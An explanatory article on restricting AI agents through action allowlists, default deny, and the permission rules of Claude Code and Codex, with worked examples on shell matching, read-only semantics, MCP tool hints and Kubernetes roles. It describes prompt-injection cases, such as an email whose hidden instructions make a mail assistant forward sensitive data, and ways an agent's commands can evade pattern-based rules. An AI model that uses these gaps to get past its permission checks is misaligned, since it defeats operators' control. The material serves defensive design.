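# Restricting AI agents to read-only or permitted actions

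## What is an action allowlist, and what can it prevent?

An action allowlist is a list of the operations that an AI agent may carry out. Software outside the model stores the list and blocks any operation that is not on it. An agent here means a language model that can use tools to search files, run commands, query a database or send a message, and that chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. An agent that investigates outages might have permission to read logs and performance figures but not to restart a server. The idea comes from research in the 1960s and 1970s on computers that many people shared.

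### How an agent acts

A language model produces only text, so other software must carry out its actions. Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works* (as of autumn 2026), describes this process as a loop. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The application runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives nearly the same account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex and notes that one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

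An allowlist works because the model only requests an action, and ordinary code carries it out. If the model outputs a call to delete a file, the file remains until that code runs the call. The code can first compare the call with a list of permitted actions, then either run it or return a refusal, and the model continues from there. This comparison takes some care because there are many ways to write the same shell command. The software can also leave a forbidden tool out of the descriptions it sends, so that the tool never appears in the model's input.

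Developers cannot inspect some tool calls before the calls run. Anthropic runs its web search and hosted code execution tools on its own servers, and the developer's application usually sees those calls only after they have finished. The developer can still decide whether to enable each tool.

### Why a rule binds and an instruction does not

If an operator writes "never delete files" in the prompt instead of using an allowlist, the model will usually comply, but the instruction's effect depends on the other text the model takes in. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code enforces the permission rules, while written instructions affect what the model attempts but don't change its permissions. Similarly, the prompt for Codex describes its sandbox, meaning the limits that the operating system sets on the files and network addresses a process can reach. The description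 may save the model some futile attempts, but the limits would hold without it.

Training has the same weakness as prompting. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained never to do something will refrain only with some probability, which varies with the input and its context. The paper describes a hypothetical gatekeeper model that correctly rejects 99% of unauthorised requests, and points out that an attacker can exploit the other 1%. Even without a clever attacker, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

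Code that checks calls against an allowlist gives the same result for the same call, whatever the model has read. People can also inspect and test that code in ways that aren't yet possible with a model, though the code can still have bugs and the list can contain bad entries.

### Permission rather than exclusion

A denylist, by contrast, names the operations that may not run and allows everything else. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, uses the older word *whitelist* for an allowlist and describes it as a list of discrete things, such as hosts or applications, that an organisation has approved for use. It describes a denylist as a documented list of specific elements that a policy blocks. For agents, the things on the list are operations. If an agent attempts an operation that nobody anticipated, a denylist lets it run but an allowlist refuses it. Refusing whatever matches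 no entry is called default deny.

The classic argument for default deny appears in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that set out eight design principles for protecting shared computers. Under fail-safe defaults, Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". They reason that a fault in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something it should have allowed, which people notice quickly because their work stops. If the mechanism works by exclusion, a fault tends to allow something it should have refused, and nobody may notice in normal use. They credit the principle to E. Glaser in 1965, and Saltzer (1974) had already put it first among the lessons of Multics, an early time-sharing system.

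This argument is stronger for agents because their tools change. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and Bolin mentions that an MCP server can change the tools it offers mid-session. An existing denylist has no entry for a new tool, but default deny blocks the tool until someone adds it to the allowlist.

Default deny protects against omissions, but not against entries that are too broad. A rule that allows every shell command lets through harmful commands nobody anticipated, just as a denylist would. People may notice wrongful refusals quickly when they are at the keyboard, but when software refuses an agent's call, the refusal goes back to the model, which may try another route or give a less complete answer. The operator will learn of the mistake only by reading the record of refusals or by wondering why the work is poor.

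Least privilege is the other principle behind an allowlist. Saltzer and Schroeder hold that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. They make the modest claim that the principle "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". It also shortens any later investigation, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege.

Both principles rely on a third from the same paper, complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a wall around each protected object, with a guard at its only door. An allowlist is the guard's instructions, and even good instructions do little if an agent can get in through a second door.

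The 1975 principle is hard to apply to an agent because an agent has no fixed job. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can declare its permissions when the user installs it, but an agent's job depends on the user's latest request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent told to comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a service where programmers keep code and track problems. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs only to read it and no longer needs permission to write.

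### Three sources of harm

An agent can do damage because the model makes an error, because it misreads a request, or because someone else has taken over its instructions. A model error might be an invented file name or a command aimed at the wrong server. The model can misread a request even when it has its facts right, since a request like "clean up the old branches" doesn't specify which branches count as old. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) lists ambiguous requests among the practical obstacles to securing agents, because a wrong interpretation can lead an agent to disclose information the user didn't mean to share.

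The third source is prompt injection, which Anthropic defines as an attacker's attempt to override or manipulate an assistant's instructions by inserting malicious text. The attacker does not need access to the conversation. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) explains that the text sits in a web page, a PDF or an email, the agent fetches that material with a tool, and the result joins the conversation on which the model bases its next step.

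An allowlist blocks an unlisted action whichever of these causes is behind it. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of security risks from an open community of software specialists, defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets a system do damage "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Its main example is an assistant that summarises a person's incoming mail. The developer picked a mail tool that can also send messages. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it. A tool that could only read mail would have prevented this. It would also have stopped the assistant from sending a half-finished draft by mistake, or from replying to an email because it took "deal with this" to mean "reply".

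An action allowlist checks only the name of an operation and perhaps its arguments, so it works without detecting attacks or errors. A filter against prompt injection, by contrast, has to recognise the attack, and a better model has to avoid the error. This is the allowlist's main advantage while detection remains unreliable. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its risk catalogue on August 3. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection stayed first and excessive agency rose from sixth in the 2025 edition to third.

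An allowlist limits the damage but does not eliminate it, because permitted operations can also cause harm. The mail assistant without a send function can still write a false summary. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an agent assigned to fetch a company report from the web and email a summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can plant text in the report, and the agent will deliver it using only permitted calls. Reading is also risky, because an agent may later repeat anything it reads.

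### Excess and missing permission

Let A be the set of operations an allowlist lets the agent perform, and N the set its task needs. Excess permission is A − N, the operations the agent may perform but doesn't need. Missing permission is N − A, the operations it needs but isn't allowed to perform. Least privilege requires A − N to be empty, and the agent usually can't finish its task unless N − A is empty too.

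An agent might be asked to find out why an online shop's checkout is failing and open a ticket for the engineers. Ten operations are available, and the task needs four of them. The operator's allowlist includes three of those four, plus two that the task doesn't need.

| | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed** | read logs; read performance figures; read release history | open a ticket |
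| **Not needed** | read customer records; restart the service | change settings; undo a release; delete logs; create an account |

The allowlist permits five operations, but two of them (40%) are irrelevant to the agent's task. It also omits one of the four operations the task requires, so the agent cannot finish. Comparing only the totals, five allowed and four needed, would not reveal either problem.

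The missing permission shows up on the first run, when no ticket appears, but the excess permission causes no trouble until a model error or an injected instruction leads the agent to use it. An operator who adjusts the list only in response to complaints will therefore keep adding entries and seldom remove one, and A will grow. Maintaining least privilege requires someone to check the list for permissions the agent doesn't need.

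The counts also don't show how much harm each operation can do. Restarting the checkout service and reading customer records are one operation each, but the first causes a short outage and the second may expose thousands of people's data. The counts also depend on what is treated as a single operation, which is why OWASP warns against open-ended tools. If an agent needs to write output to a file and the developer gives it a tool that runs any shell command, the list grows by only one entry, but the agent can now do anything a shell can do. A tool that only writes files would have met the same need. N is also partly a guess, because the logs may show that the fault is in the settings, which the agent would then need to read as well.

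### The two places a limit can sit

An operator can enforce A in the software that runs the agent, in the system that receives the call, or in both.

The software that runs the agent can refuse a tool call before sending it. Claude Code evaluates permission rules within its own process before a tool runs, according to University of Vermont guidance updated on August 31, 2026. A check at this point can use the tool's name and arguments, and the operator can write a different list for each agent. The check works only on calls that pass through it with enough detail to evaluate. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

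The receiving system checks the credential, which is the token, role or account used to make the call. A database, for example, checks whether the account may run the query, but has no information about the agent or its task. OWASP describes a tool meant only for reading data that connects to a database under an account that can also insert, update and delete records. A fault in the tool could therefore change or delete data. OWASP advises putting authorisation in the receiving system and checking every request there against policy, rather than leaving the decision to the model. This check applies however the request arrives. It is also less precise, because one account often serves many tasks and the database cannot distinguish the queries needed for the current task from those that are not.

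When a call must pass both checks, the agent can do only what both lists permit. If the checkout agent's credential does not allow restarts, the excess falls from two operations to one, even though the agent's own list still includes restarts. Likewise, adding the missing "open a ticket" operation to the agent's list has no effect until the ticket system also accepts the agent's credential. If the agent has a general-purpose shell and can get at the credential from there, it can contact the receiving system directly, bypassing the narrower tools that the operator meant it to use. The credential may then be the only limit on what the agent can do in that system.

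## How does software decide whether a call is on the list?

Each entry on an allowlist is a pattern. Whether a call is allowed depends on which part of the call a pattern covers and which rule takes precedence when several match. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code and OpenAI's for Codex explain both points in enough detail to trace a command from request to outcome. Some agents have no such rules. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agent systems. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, gives the model one shell tool and limits only its cost and number of steps.

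### Claude Code: deny, then ask, then allow

A rule in Claude Code names a tool and may add a pattern in parentheses. `Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands, so the rule `Bash` covers all of them. `Bash(npm test)` covers one exact command, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. `Bash(git log *)` covers every command that begins with `git log`, because the asterisk stands for any text. `Bash(ls *)` covers the file-listing command `ls` with any options, but without the space, `Bash(ls*)` also covers an unrelated program named `lsof`.

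The operator puts each rule on one of three lists. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule makes Claude Code ask a person to approve it, and an allow rule lets it run without asking. According to Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026, Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches, regardless of how specific each rule is. If `Bash(aws *)` is on the deny list, Claude Code blocks every command for Amazon's cloud service. It blocks even `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, when an allow rule names that exact command.

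An operator therefore can't permit one command in a family by denying the family and allowing the exception. The operator can instead allow that one command and leave the family off the deny list, but the other commands are then treated like any other unlisted call. File rules are slightly more flexible because the deny list can include exceptions. For example, `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks every file whose name ends in `.env` except `sample.env`, provided both entries come from the same source.

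A deny rule in any settings file also overrides an allow rule in any other. Anthropic documents one exception. A user can install an extension called a mod, which can approve a call that a deny rule would block. By default, a mod cannot do this if the machine has centrally managed settings or the session runs under a Team or Enterprise login.

### Codex: the strictest match wins

Codex treats a command as a list of words and compares the first words with a pattern. OpenAI's documentation page *Rules*, which still marked the feature as experimental in late May 2026, gives the example `["gh", "pr", "view"]`. This pattern matches any command that starts with those three words, which display a proposed code change on GitHub. A position in the pattern can also hold alternatives. A sample file in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* uses `["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]]` to match commands that display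 one proposed change or list them all.

Each Codex rule has a decision of `forbidden`, `prompt` or `allow`. When several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. Claude Code gets the same result by checking its lists from strictest to mildest and stopping at the first match. A narrow `allow` therefore can't make an exception to a broad `forbidden` in Codex either.

A Codex rule can also include a written reason, which Codex may show in the prompt or the refusal. OpenAI suggests using it to name an alternative, such as a different search program. When only the model sees the refusal, this gives it something permitted to try next.

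In other systems, the order of the rules determines the outcome. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes agent software that first applies a set of fixed refusals, then checks the operator's rules from top to bottom and applies the first match. In this design, a narrow allow rule placed above a broad deny rule makes an exception to it. But moving a line can change the policy, so a reviewer has to read the rules in order and can't judge an entry alone.

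### Pre-approval and restriction

In both products, listing three commands under "allow" in the settings file does not limit the agent to those three.

In Claude Code an allow rule is a pre-approval. It removes the prompt for matching calls and does nothing to the rest. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a library for building agents on the same software, sets out the full order as of late November 2026:

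1. Hooks, which are the operator's own checking programs, can block the call.
2. Deny rules can block it.
3. Ask rules can send it for confirmation.
4. The permission mode, a general setting for the session, can approve it.
5. Allow rules can approve it.
6. The developer's application decides whatever remains.

Claude Code checks the permission mode before the allow rules. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it approves almost everything at step 4, so the allow rules have almost no effect. An operator who selects this mode and allows only the file-reading tool still has an agent that can edit files and run shell commands.

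The `dontAsk` mode comes closest to default deny, because it refuses every call that would otherwise cause a prompt. Anthropic recommends combining it with an allow list for a locked-down agent. Some unlisted calls still run because they would not have caused a prompt. These include file reads inside the working directory, calls that start a helper agent, and shell commands that Claude Code recognises as read-only. The set A of operations the agent may perform is therefore larger than the written allow list, even in this strictest mode. To remove a tool entirely, the operator has to put its bare name on the deny list.

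An `allow` decision in Codex lets a command run without a prompt and outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of late May 2026 Codex by default runs commands in the working directory without asking, but the operating system denies them network access and lets them write only in the workspace. An unlisted command can therefore still run within those limits. Displaying a proposed change from GitHub requires the network, so an operator might write a rule for that one command. OpenAI recommends rules for such specific exceptions. An overly broad pattern is riskier here than it would be if `allow` only skipped the prompt, because every command it covers also runs without the file and network limits.

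Allow lists also grow as people approve commands. When a person approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, the software saves a rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository. For `git status && npm test`, it saves a rule for `npm test`. Codex also writes such approvals to a rules file. It may propose the pattern itself, and OpenAI advises users to review these proposals carefully. A person who wants to get back to work has little reason to consider what else the pattern will match.

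### Why shell commands are hard to match

A shell tool's main input is usually a single string containing a short program. The line `npm test && git push` runs the tests and, if they pass, sends the code to a shared server. Software that checks only whether the line begins with `npm test` would approve the upload too.

The first word of a command line can also differ from the command that matters. In `timeout 30 npm test`, the program `timeout` runs the tests and stops them if they are still running after thirty seconds. An option at the end of the line can change what a command does. `find build -type f` lists the files in a folder, and adding `-delete` removes them. Researchers have reported flaws in how agents match commands, and *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) attributes such flaws to matching based on how a command is written rather than what it does.

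Claude Code splits a line of joined commands at the shell's separators, such as `&&`, `;` and `|`, and checks each part. It runs the line without a prompt only if every part matches an allow rule or is a read-only command. If any part matches a deny rule, Claude Code blocks the whole line, even if that part is inside a loop or another command.

Before matching, Claude Code also removes a fixed set of wrappers, including `timeout`, so that a rule for `npm test` still applies to the example above. It does not remove other programs that run commands. For example, `devbox run` runs commands in a prepared environment, so the rule `Bash(devbox run *)` pre-approves any command that can follow those words. Anthropic advises writing one rule for each inner command instead, such as `Bash(devbox run npm test)`. When an option turns a search into a deletion, as with `find`, no rule ending in an asterisk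 can approve the command. The operator has to write a rule for the exact command or answer the prompt.

A wildcard in the middle of a pattern can match more than its author intended. In `Bash(git * main)`, the asterisk matches any git operation and any options before it, and some of those options make git start another program. Claude Code shows a warning at startup when an allow rule is written like this.

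Claude Code often applies the same pattern more narrowly in an allow rule than in a deny rule. An allow rule for `src/**` covers only the `src` folder directly under the current directory, while a deny rule covers a folder of that name at any depth. If a file is a link to another file, an allow rule must match both the link and its target, but a deny rule needs to match only one. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice about fail-safe defaults, because doubtful cases tend to end in a question to the user or a refusal.

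These precautions still operate on the text of the command. Anthropic writes that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program", so the same program may not match if it is started in a different form. A deny rule for `git push` will stop most uploads that the agent attempts by mistake or out of habit. An operator who needs certainty has to withhold upload rights from the agent's credential or use a sandbox to keep the agent's commands from reaching the server.

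Splitting has a drawback too, because one forbidden part also blocks the harmless parts. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a research group that used command rules to keep a coding agent away from part of the group's code. The group counted 64 refusals over seven weeks of ordinary work in June and July 2026. In 54 of them (84%), the agent had chained several commands in one line and only one contained a guarded term. The figures come from one project and count a repeated attempt as a new refusal, so the share may differ elsewhere. They suggest that a log of refusals can exaggerate how often an agent attempts something forbidden, because most of the commands in a refused line may have been harmless.

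### When the software cannot parse a command

Besides joined commands, a shell line can contain variables, loops, or commands whose output becomes part of another command. The two products differ in how much of this syntax they are designed to interpret.

Codex splits a shell line into separate commands only if the line consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. It then checks each command and applies the strictest result. If the line contains anything else, such as a variable, a wildcard or an instruction to save the output to a file, Codex treats the whole line as a single command. A rule that allows `npm test` therefore does not match `npm test > results.txt`, because Codex compares the rule with the call that starts the shell, which doesn't begin with `npm`.

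OpenAI describes this as conservative behaviour, which is true for allow rules because the command loses its exemption and goes back to the sandbox and the usual approval settings. For forbidden rules, the behaviour is more permissive, because a pattern that names an inner command doesn't match the unsplit script. The operator then depends on the sandbox and the approval settings to stop the command.

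Claude Code tries to interpret more, and it looks for denied commands inside nested structures. When it can't fully parse a line, it asks for approval instead of treating the line as read-only. For example, if the model writes `npm test &&` with nothing after the operator, Claude Code doesn't split the line, and a rule for `npm *` won't approve it. Claude Code also asks for approval when a command is longer than 10,000 characters.

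Both designs rest on the principle that software should approve a command only if it has read it exactly, but this is hard to put into practice. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) turned thirty design decisions for agent software into a checklist and applied it to a desktop system that Joshi had built. The system failed the items on reading shell commands exactly and on putting refusals before other rules. Joshi assessed only this one product, with no second rater, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the field, but it shows that a builder can know the right rule and write it down without having it working.

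### Six commands and one rule file

The following file uses the format in Anthropic's *Configure permissions* as of late May 2026. It allows a project's scripts and local commits, requires approval before a release, and denies uploads.

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm run *)", "Bash(git commit *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(npm run release *)"],
    "deny":  ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
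}
```

The outcomes below follow Anthropic's documentation of late November 2026. Manual mode is the setting in which a person answers prompts.

| Command | Manual | `dontAsk` | `bypassPermissions` | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `npm run test` | Runs | Runs | Runs | An allow rule matches. |
| `timeout 60 npm run test` | Runs | Runs | Runs | Claude Code removes `timeout`, and the same allow rule matches. |
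| `git status && git commit -m "Fix typo"` | Runs | Runs | Runs | `git status` only reads, and an allow rule matches the commit. |
| `mkdir reports` | Asks | Refuses | Runs | No rule matches, so the mode decides. |
| `npm run release` | Asks | Refuses | Asks | The ask rule comes before the broader allow rule. |
| `npm run test && git push` | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | One part matches the deny rule. |

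The rule file doesn't pre-approve the command `mkdir reports`, which creates a folder, or mention it at all. Depending on a setting outside the three lists, the software's response can range from refusing the command to approving it automatically. Someone who reviews only the lists therefore can't tell whether the agent may create a folder.

Similar rules would give partly different results in Codex. With `npm run` as an allowed pattern, `npm run test` would run outside the sandbox. The version with `timeout` starts with a different word, so under the documented matching rules it would not match the pattern and would stay under the normal limits. Codex would create the folder without asking, because its default settings allow changes in the workspace. It would refuse the last command, as Claude Code does, if a rule forbade `git push`.

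### Tools with named arguments

A call is easier to check when the tool has a separate field for each piece of information than when it takes shell text. Suppose the agent investigating the failing checkout has a tool named `restart_service` with two fields, `service` and `environment`. A rule can permit the call only when `environment` equals `staging`, the copy used for testing. The software can check this by comparing two values, without parsing a command line.

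Jin and colleagues give this kind of rule a general form. A rule consists of a test on the tool's name, a test on its arguments, a test on the current state of the session, and an outcome. For a call with name n and arguments a, in state Σ, the rule matches when

q_name(n) ∧ q_args(a) ∧ q_state(Σ)

is true, which means that all three tests succeed. In the example, q_name checks for `restart_service`, q_args checks for `staging`, and q_state might check that the session isn't in a read-only mode. A shell command fits the same formula, but its whole meaning sits in one argument, so q_args has to include a parser for the shell language.

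Typed rules alone don't provide default deny. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, a call to a known tool runs if it matches no rule, passes the fixed checks and doesn't require confirmation. An operator who wants a strict allowlist still needs a final rule that refuses everything else.

In Claude Code, an operator could try to limit the download program `curl` to GitHub by writing the address into a shell rule. But the pattern fails to match a legitimate request if an option comes before the address or if the address starts with `https` instead of `http`. Claude Code's own tool for fetching pages takes the address as a field, and a rule such as `WebFetch(domain:github.com)` compares only the host name, ignoring capitalization. Subdomains need their own entry. The rule governs only that tool, so an agent that may also run `curl` can reach other sites through the shell.

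Claude Code matches tools from MCP servers by server name and tool name. An allow rule can use a wildcard only after naming a particular server, so `mcp__github__get_*` works, but a rule to pre-approve every tool from every server has no effect. A deny rule can block every tool from every server. A tool's name doesn't reliably indicate what it does, however, so a wildcard on `get_` limits pre-approval to read-only tools only if the server's developers reserve that prefix for them.

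Claude Code can also match the value of a single field, but for built-in tools it does this only in deny and ask rules because, according to Anthropic, one acceptable value doesn't make the whole call safe. For example, a restart in `staging` may be harmless for one service and disruptive for another, but an allow rule that checked only `environment` would allow both. Field rules compare against the literal value that the model sends, so a rule written for a model's short name doesn't match its full identifier. A call that omits the field never matches.

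A named argument can still be hard to check. If a database tool takes a free-form query in a single field, a rule has to parse the query just as it would parse a shell command, because the query is a program in another language. A tool that takes a customer number and returns that customer's orders leaves much less to interpret. Rules about narrow tools are therefore easier to get right, which is a second reason for OWASP's warning against open-ended tools.

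### Testing the rules

Because a pattern can match more or less than its author expects, Codex lets the author attach examples to a rule. Those under `match` are commands that the rule should cover, and those under `not_match` are commands that it should leave alone. Here is a small rule in that format:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["npm", "run", ["test", "lint"]],
    decision = "allow",
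    match = ["npm run test", "npm run lint"],
    not_match = ["npm run release", "npm --silent run test"],
)
```

Codex checks the examples when it loads the file, so it can catch a mistake before the rule takes effect. If someone later shortens the pattern to `["npm", "run"]`, the example `npm run release` will match when it shouldn't, and the check will show that the rule permits too much. The last example is a command that the rule doesn't permit, a gap its author has accepted. The command runs the same tests with less output, but the option comes before `run`, so the opening words don't match the pattern. OpenAI's sample for `gh pr view` includes a similar case, where an option between `pr` and `view` prevents a match.

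OpenAI also provides a command, `codex execpolicy check`, that takes a rule file and a sample command and reports the matching rules and the strictest decision. Before changing a list, an operator could run it on commands from past sessions to find out which routine work the change would interrupt. Claude Code warns at startup about other kinds of errors, such as a deny rule for a tool name that doesn't exist.

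The most useful examples for testing a rule are near misses, such as a command that differs from the permitted one by a single word, because they show where the pattern ends. Extra examples that plainly match add little. All of these examples test only whether the rule matches the right commands. `npm run test` runs whatever script the project's files define under that name, and a coding agent often has permission to edit those files, so what the command does can change while the rule still passes every test.

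## What does "read-only" mean, and what does it leave exposed?

A read-only operation is meant to retrieve information without changing the system it queries. The term is hard to define because a script can do more than its name suggests. An operator can judge whether an operation is read-only by its name, its author's label, its observed effects, or what the credential permits.

These tests can give different answers for the same line. Suppose the online shop's support database contains a function named `close_ticket`, and the agent sends the query `SELECT close_ticket(4021)`. In SQL, the usual language for databases, `SELECT` begins a request to retrieve data. But to answer this query, the database runs the function, which marks ticket 4021 as closed.

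| Test | What the operator relies on | Result for this query |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The opening word, `SELECT` | A read |
| Label | The tool author's description | Whatever the author declared |
| Observed effects | The database before and after the query | A write |
| Credential | The rights of the database account | Usually a refusal, if the account can't change tickets |

The last row includes "usually" because several databases let a function run with the rights of the person who created it. An account that can't change tickets directly could still close one by calling such a function.

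### Reads that change something

In the strictest sense, an operation is a read if the system's state is the same afterwards as before, for every starting state and every set of arguments. Few operations on a networked system meet this standard, because most servers at least record each request in a log.

The standard for HTTP, the protocol that browsers and many other programs use to make requests, has a looser definition. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) calls a request method "safe" if the client neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. GET, which fetches a page, is safe, and DELETE is not. A safe request can still have side effects, such as adding a line to a log that eventually fills the disk and crashes the server, or charging an advertiser for a click. Fielding and colleagues reason that the client can't be held accountable for these effects because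 it did not request them.

This definition suits its original purpose, which was to let people run search engines and other automated programs that fetch pages without worrying about causing harm. It is less reassuring to an agent's operator, who wants to know whether damage will occur as well as who is responsible for it.

The safety of limiting an agent to GET requests also depends on website owners. Some publishing software chooses an action from the address of the request, such as `page?do=delete`, an example from the HTTP standard. The owner must disable such actions for GET requests. Otherwise, a program that visits every link on the site will delete pages, and so will an agent limited to GET.

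A rule against POST, the method that web forms commonly use to submit data, would also block some harmless searches, because many services accept complicated searches that way. *The HTTP QUERY Method*, a May 2025 draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, proposes a separate method for such requests, which would carry their content as POST does but count as safe.

### Harmless commands with harmful options

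The shell has no standard list of read-only commands, so the makers of coding agents compile their own. As of late November 2026, Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only commands that normally run without a prompt in every mode. The set includes `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find`, `diff` and read-only forms of `git`. Users can't edit the set, but they can add an ask or deny rule for any command in it.

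Anthropic also documents exceptions in which one of these commands still causes a prompt. Several involve an option or a combination that turns a read into something else:

- A wildcard in a `find`, `sort`, `sed` or `git` command causes a prompt unless it is in quotation marks. The shell replaces the wildcard with file names before the command runs, and the command could interpret one of those names as an option that writes or deletes.
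- Moving to another directory and then running git there causes a prompt, even if each step only reads, because git can run scripts stored in that directory.
- Saving a command's output to a file triggers a check of the destination, so `ls` is a read but `ls > out.txt` also has to pass the rules on editing files.

Another exception is the command `ps`, which lists running programs. One of its options also prints their environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. Claude Code asks before running `ps` with that option, although the command changes nothing.

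Codex has a comparable setting, `untrusted`, that runs only "known-safe read operations" automatically. As of early June 2026, OpenAI lists git options that write output or override git's configuration among those that need approval.

The exceptions in both products suggest that whether a command is read-only depends on its options and surroundings. The makers can work through these for common programs such as `find` and git, but not for a company's own scripts, which the operator has to examine separately.

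### Labels on tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides another way to identify reads. The developer of an MCP server can attach four true-or-false hints to a tool. Any hint left unset defaults to the riskier value, according to a March 2026 post by the protocol's maintainers.

| Hint | What it describes | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | False |
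| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something, rather than only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether it deals with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

Model Context Protocol's definition of read-only is stricter than HTTP's. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, states that read-only tools have no side effects "beyond computational resource usage" and do not create, update or delete data in any system. Taken literally, this definition would exclude a tool that adds a row to an audit table.

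The client, the agent software that connects to the server, has no proof that a hint is accurate. Someone who runs a malicious server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The protocol's designers argued about this before they adopted the hints. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust, and Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The July revision, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), keeps the compromise of requiring clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

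That leaves each client to decide which servers to trust. According to the March post, most clients trust any server the user has installed. Installation is weak evidence that a tool's label is accurate, since a person may install a server without knowing what each of its tools does.

Even an honest developer may not be able to describe a tool with one label. The July specification includes a sample tool, `execute_sql`, that runs whatever database query the model supplies. Whether it reads or deletes data depends on the query, but its hints stay the same for every call, so the developer should label it according to the worst thing it can do. StackOne's *MCP tool annotations*, a vendor's guide to its own product, describes deriving the hint from each action's declared effects. The product marks an action as read-only only if every effect is `read` or `search`. A general query has the effect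 `execute`, so it does not qualify. The guide also calls the HTTP method a "poor proxy" once an action has several steps. The derived hint is still only as accurate as the declared effects.

Whether a label can be trusted matters more when it relaxes a check than when it adds one. Believing an unknown server's read-only label may remove the only prompt before a deletion, while believing its destructive label causes at most an unnecessary prompt. In line with this, Codex always requires approval for a tool labelled destructive, even if the tool also has the read-only hint.

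Some products go further and use the label to decide whether a call runs. A beta feature described in GitLab's *Agent tool governance* sorts agents' tools into Read, Write and Delete. By default, Read tools run automatically, and the user must approve the others. A tool that changes data but is categorized as Read would therefore run without approval until an administrator chose a stricter setting for it.

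### Testing effects and blocking them

An operator who doubts a label can run the tool against a copy of the system and compare the copy before and after. Any difference proves that the tool writes, but finding none doesn't prove that it is read-only, because the test covers only the arguments and conditions the operator tried. For example, a report tool might create a missing index the first time it runs each month, and a test in the middle of the month would not reveal this. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* proposes that registries of MCP servers inspect the source code and check it against the labels. Inspection could find branches that a test never reaches, provided that the inspected code is the code that runs.

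A sandbox instead blocks writes as they happen. In Codex's read-only mode, the operating system prevents the agent's commands from changing files, even if a command has an unexpected option or a misleading name. But this protects only the computer where the command runs. If a command inside the sandbox can reach a remote database, the operating system handles its query only as network traffic and can't distinguish a read from a deletion. Codex turns network access off by default, which prevents this, but an agent that monitors a remote system needs some connection to it. The remote system then has to accept or reject requests based on the agent's credential.

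### A worked example: `kubectl get` and stored secrets

Kubernetes runs services in containers, which are isolated packages of software. It groups containers into pods, divides its objects among namespaces, and stores passwords, tokens and keys in objects called Secrets. Engineers control it with the `kubectl` command. Suppose the shop runs on Kubernetes and the operator wants the agent to see which checkout pods have failed. In Claude Code, the operator adds the allow rule `Bash(kubectl get *)`, because `get` only retrieves data.

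The asterisk covers every kind of object, including pods (`kubectl get pods`) and Secrets (`kubectl get secrets`). Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to get, list or watch Secrets reveals their contents, not just their names.

Whether the request succeeds depends on the permissions of the account that runs the command. Kubernetes comes with several roles, which are named sets of permissions that an administrator can give to an account. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes `view` as read-only access to most objects in a namespace, but not to Secrets, roles or the bindings that assign roles. The `edit` role also allows changing most objects and reading Secrets. The table shows what would happen with each role in the shop's namespace.

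| Command | Agent's allow rule | Account with `view` | Account with `edit` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `kubectl get pods` | Matches | Lists the pods | Lists the pods |
| `kubectl get secrets -o yaml` | Matches | Refuses | Shows the contents |
| `kubectl get rolebindings` | Matches | Refuses | Refuses |
| `kubectl delete pod checkout-1` | Doesn't match | Refuses | Deletes the pod if the call gets through |

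The agent's rule is the same in both columns, but with `edit` it pre-approves reading the shop's passwords.

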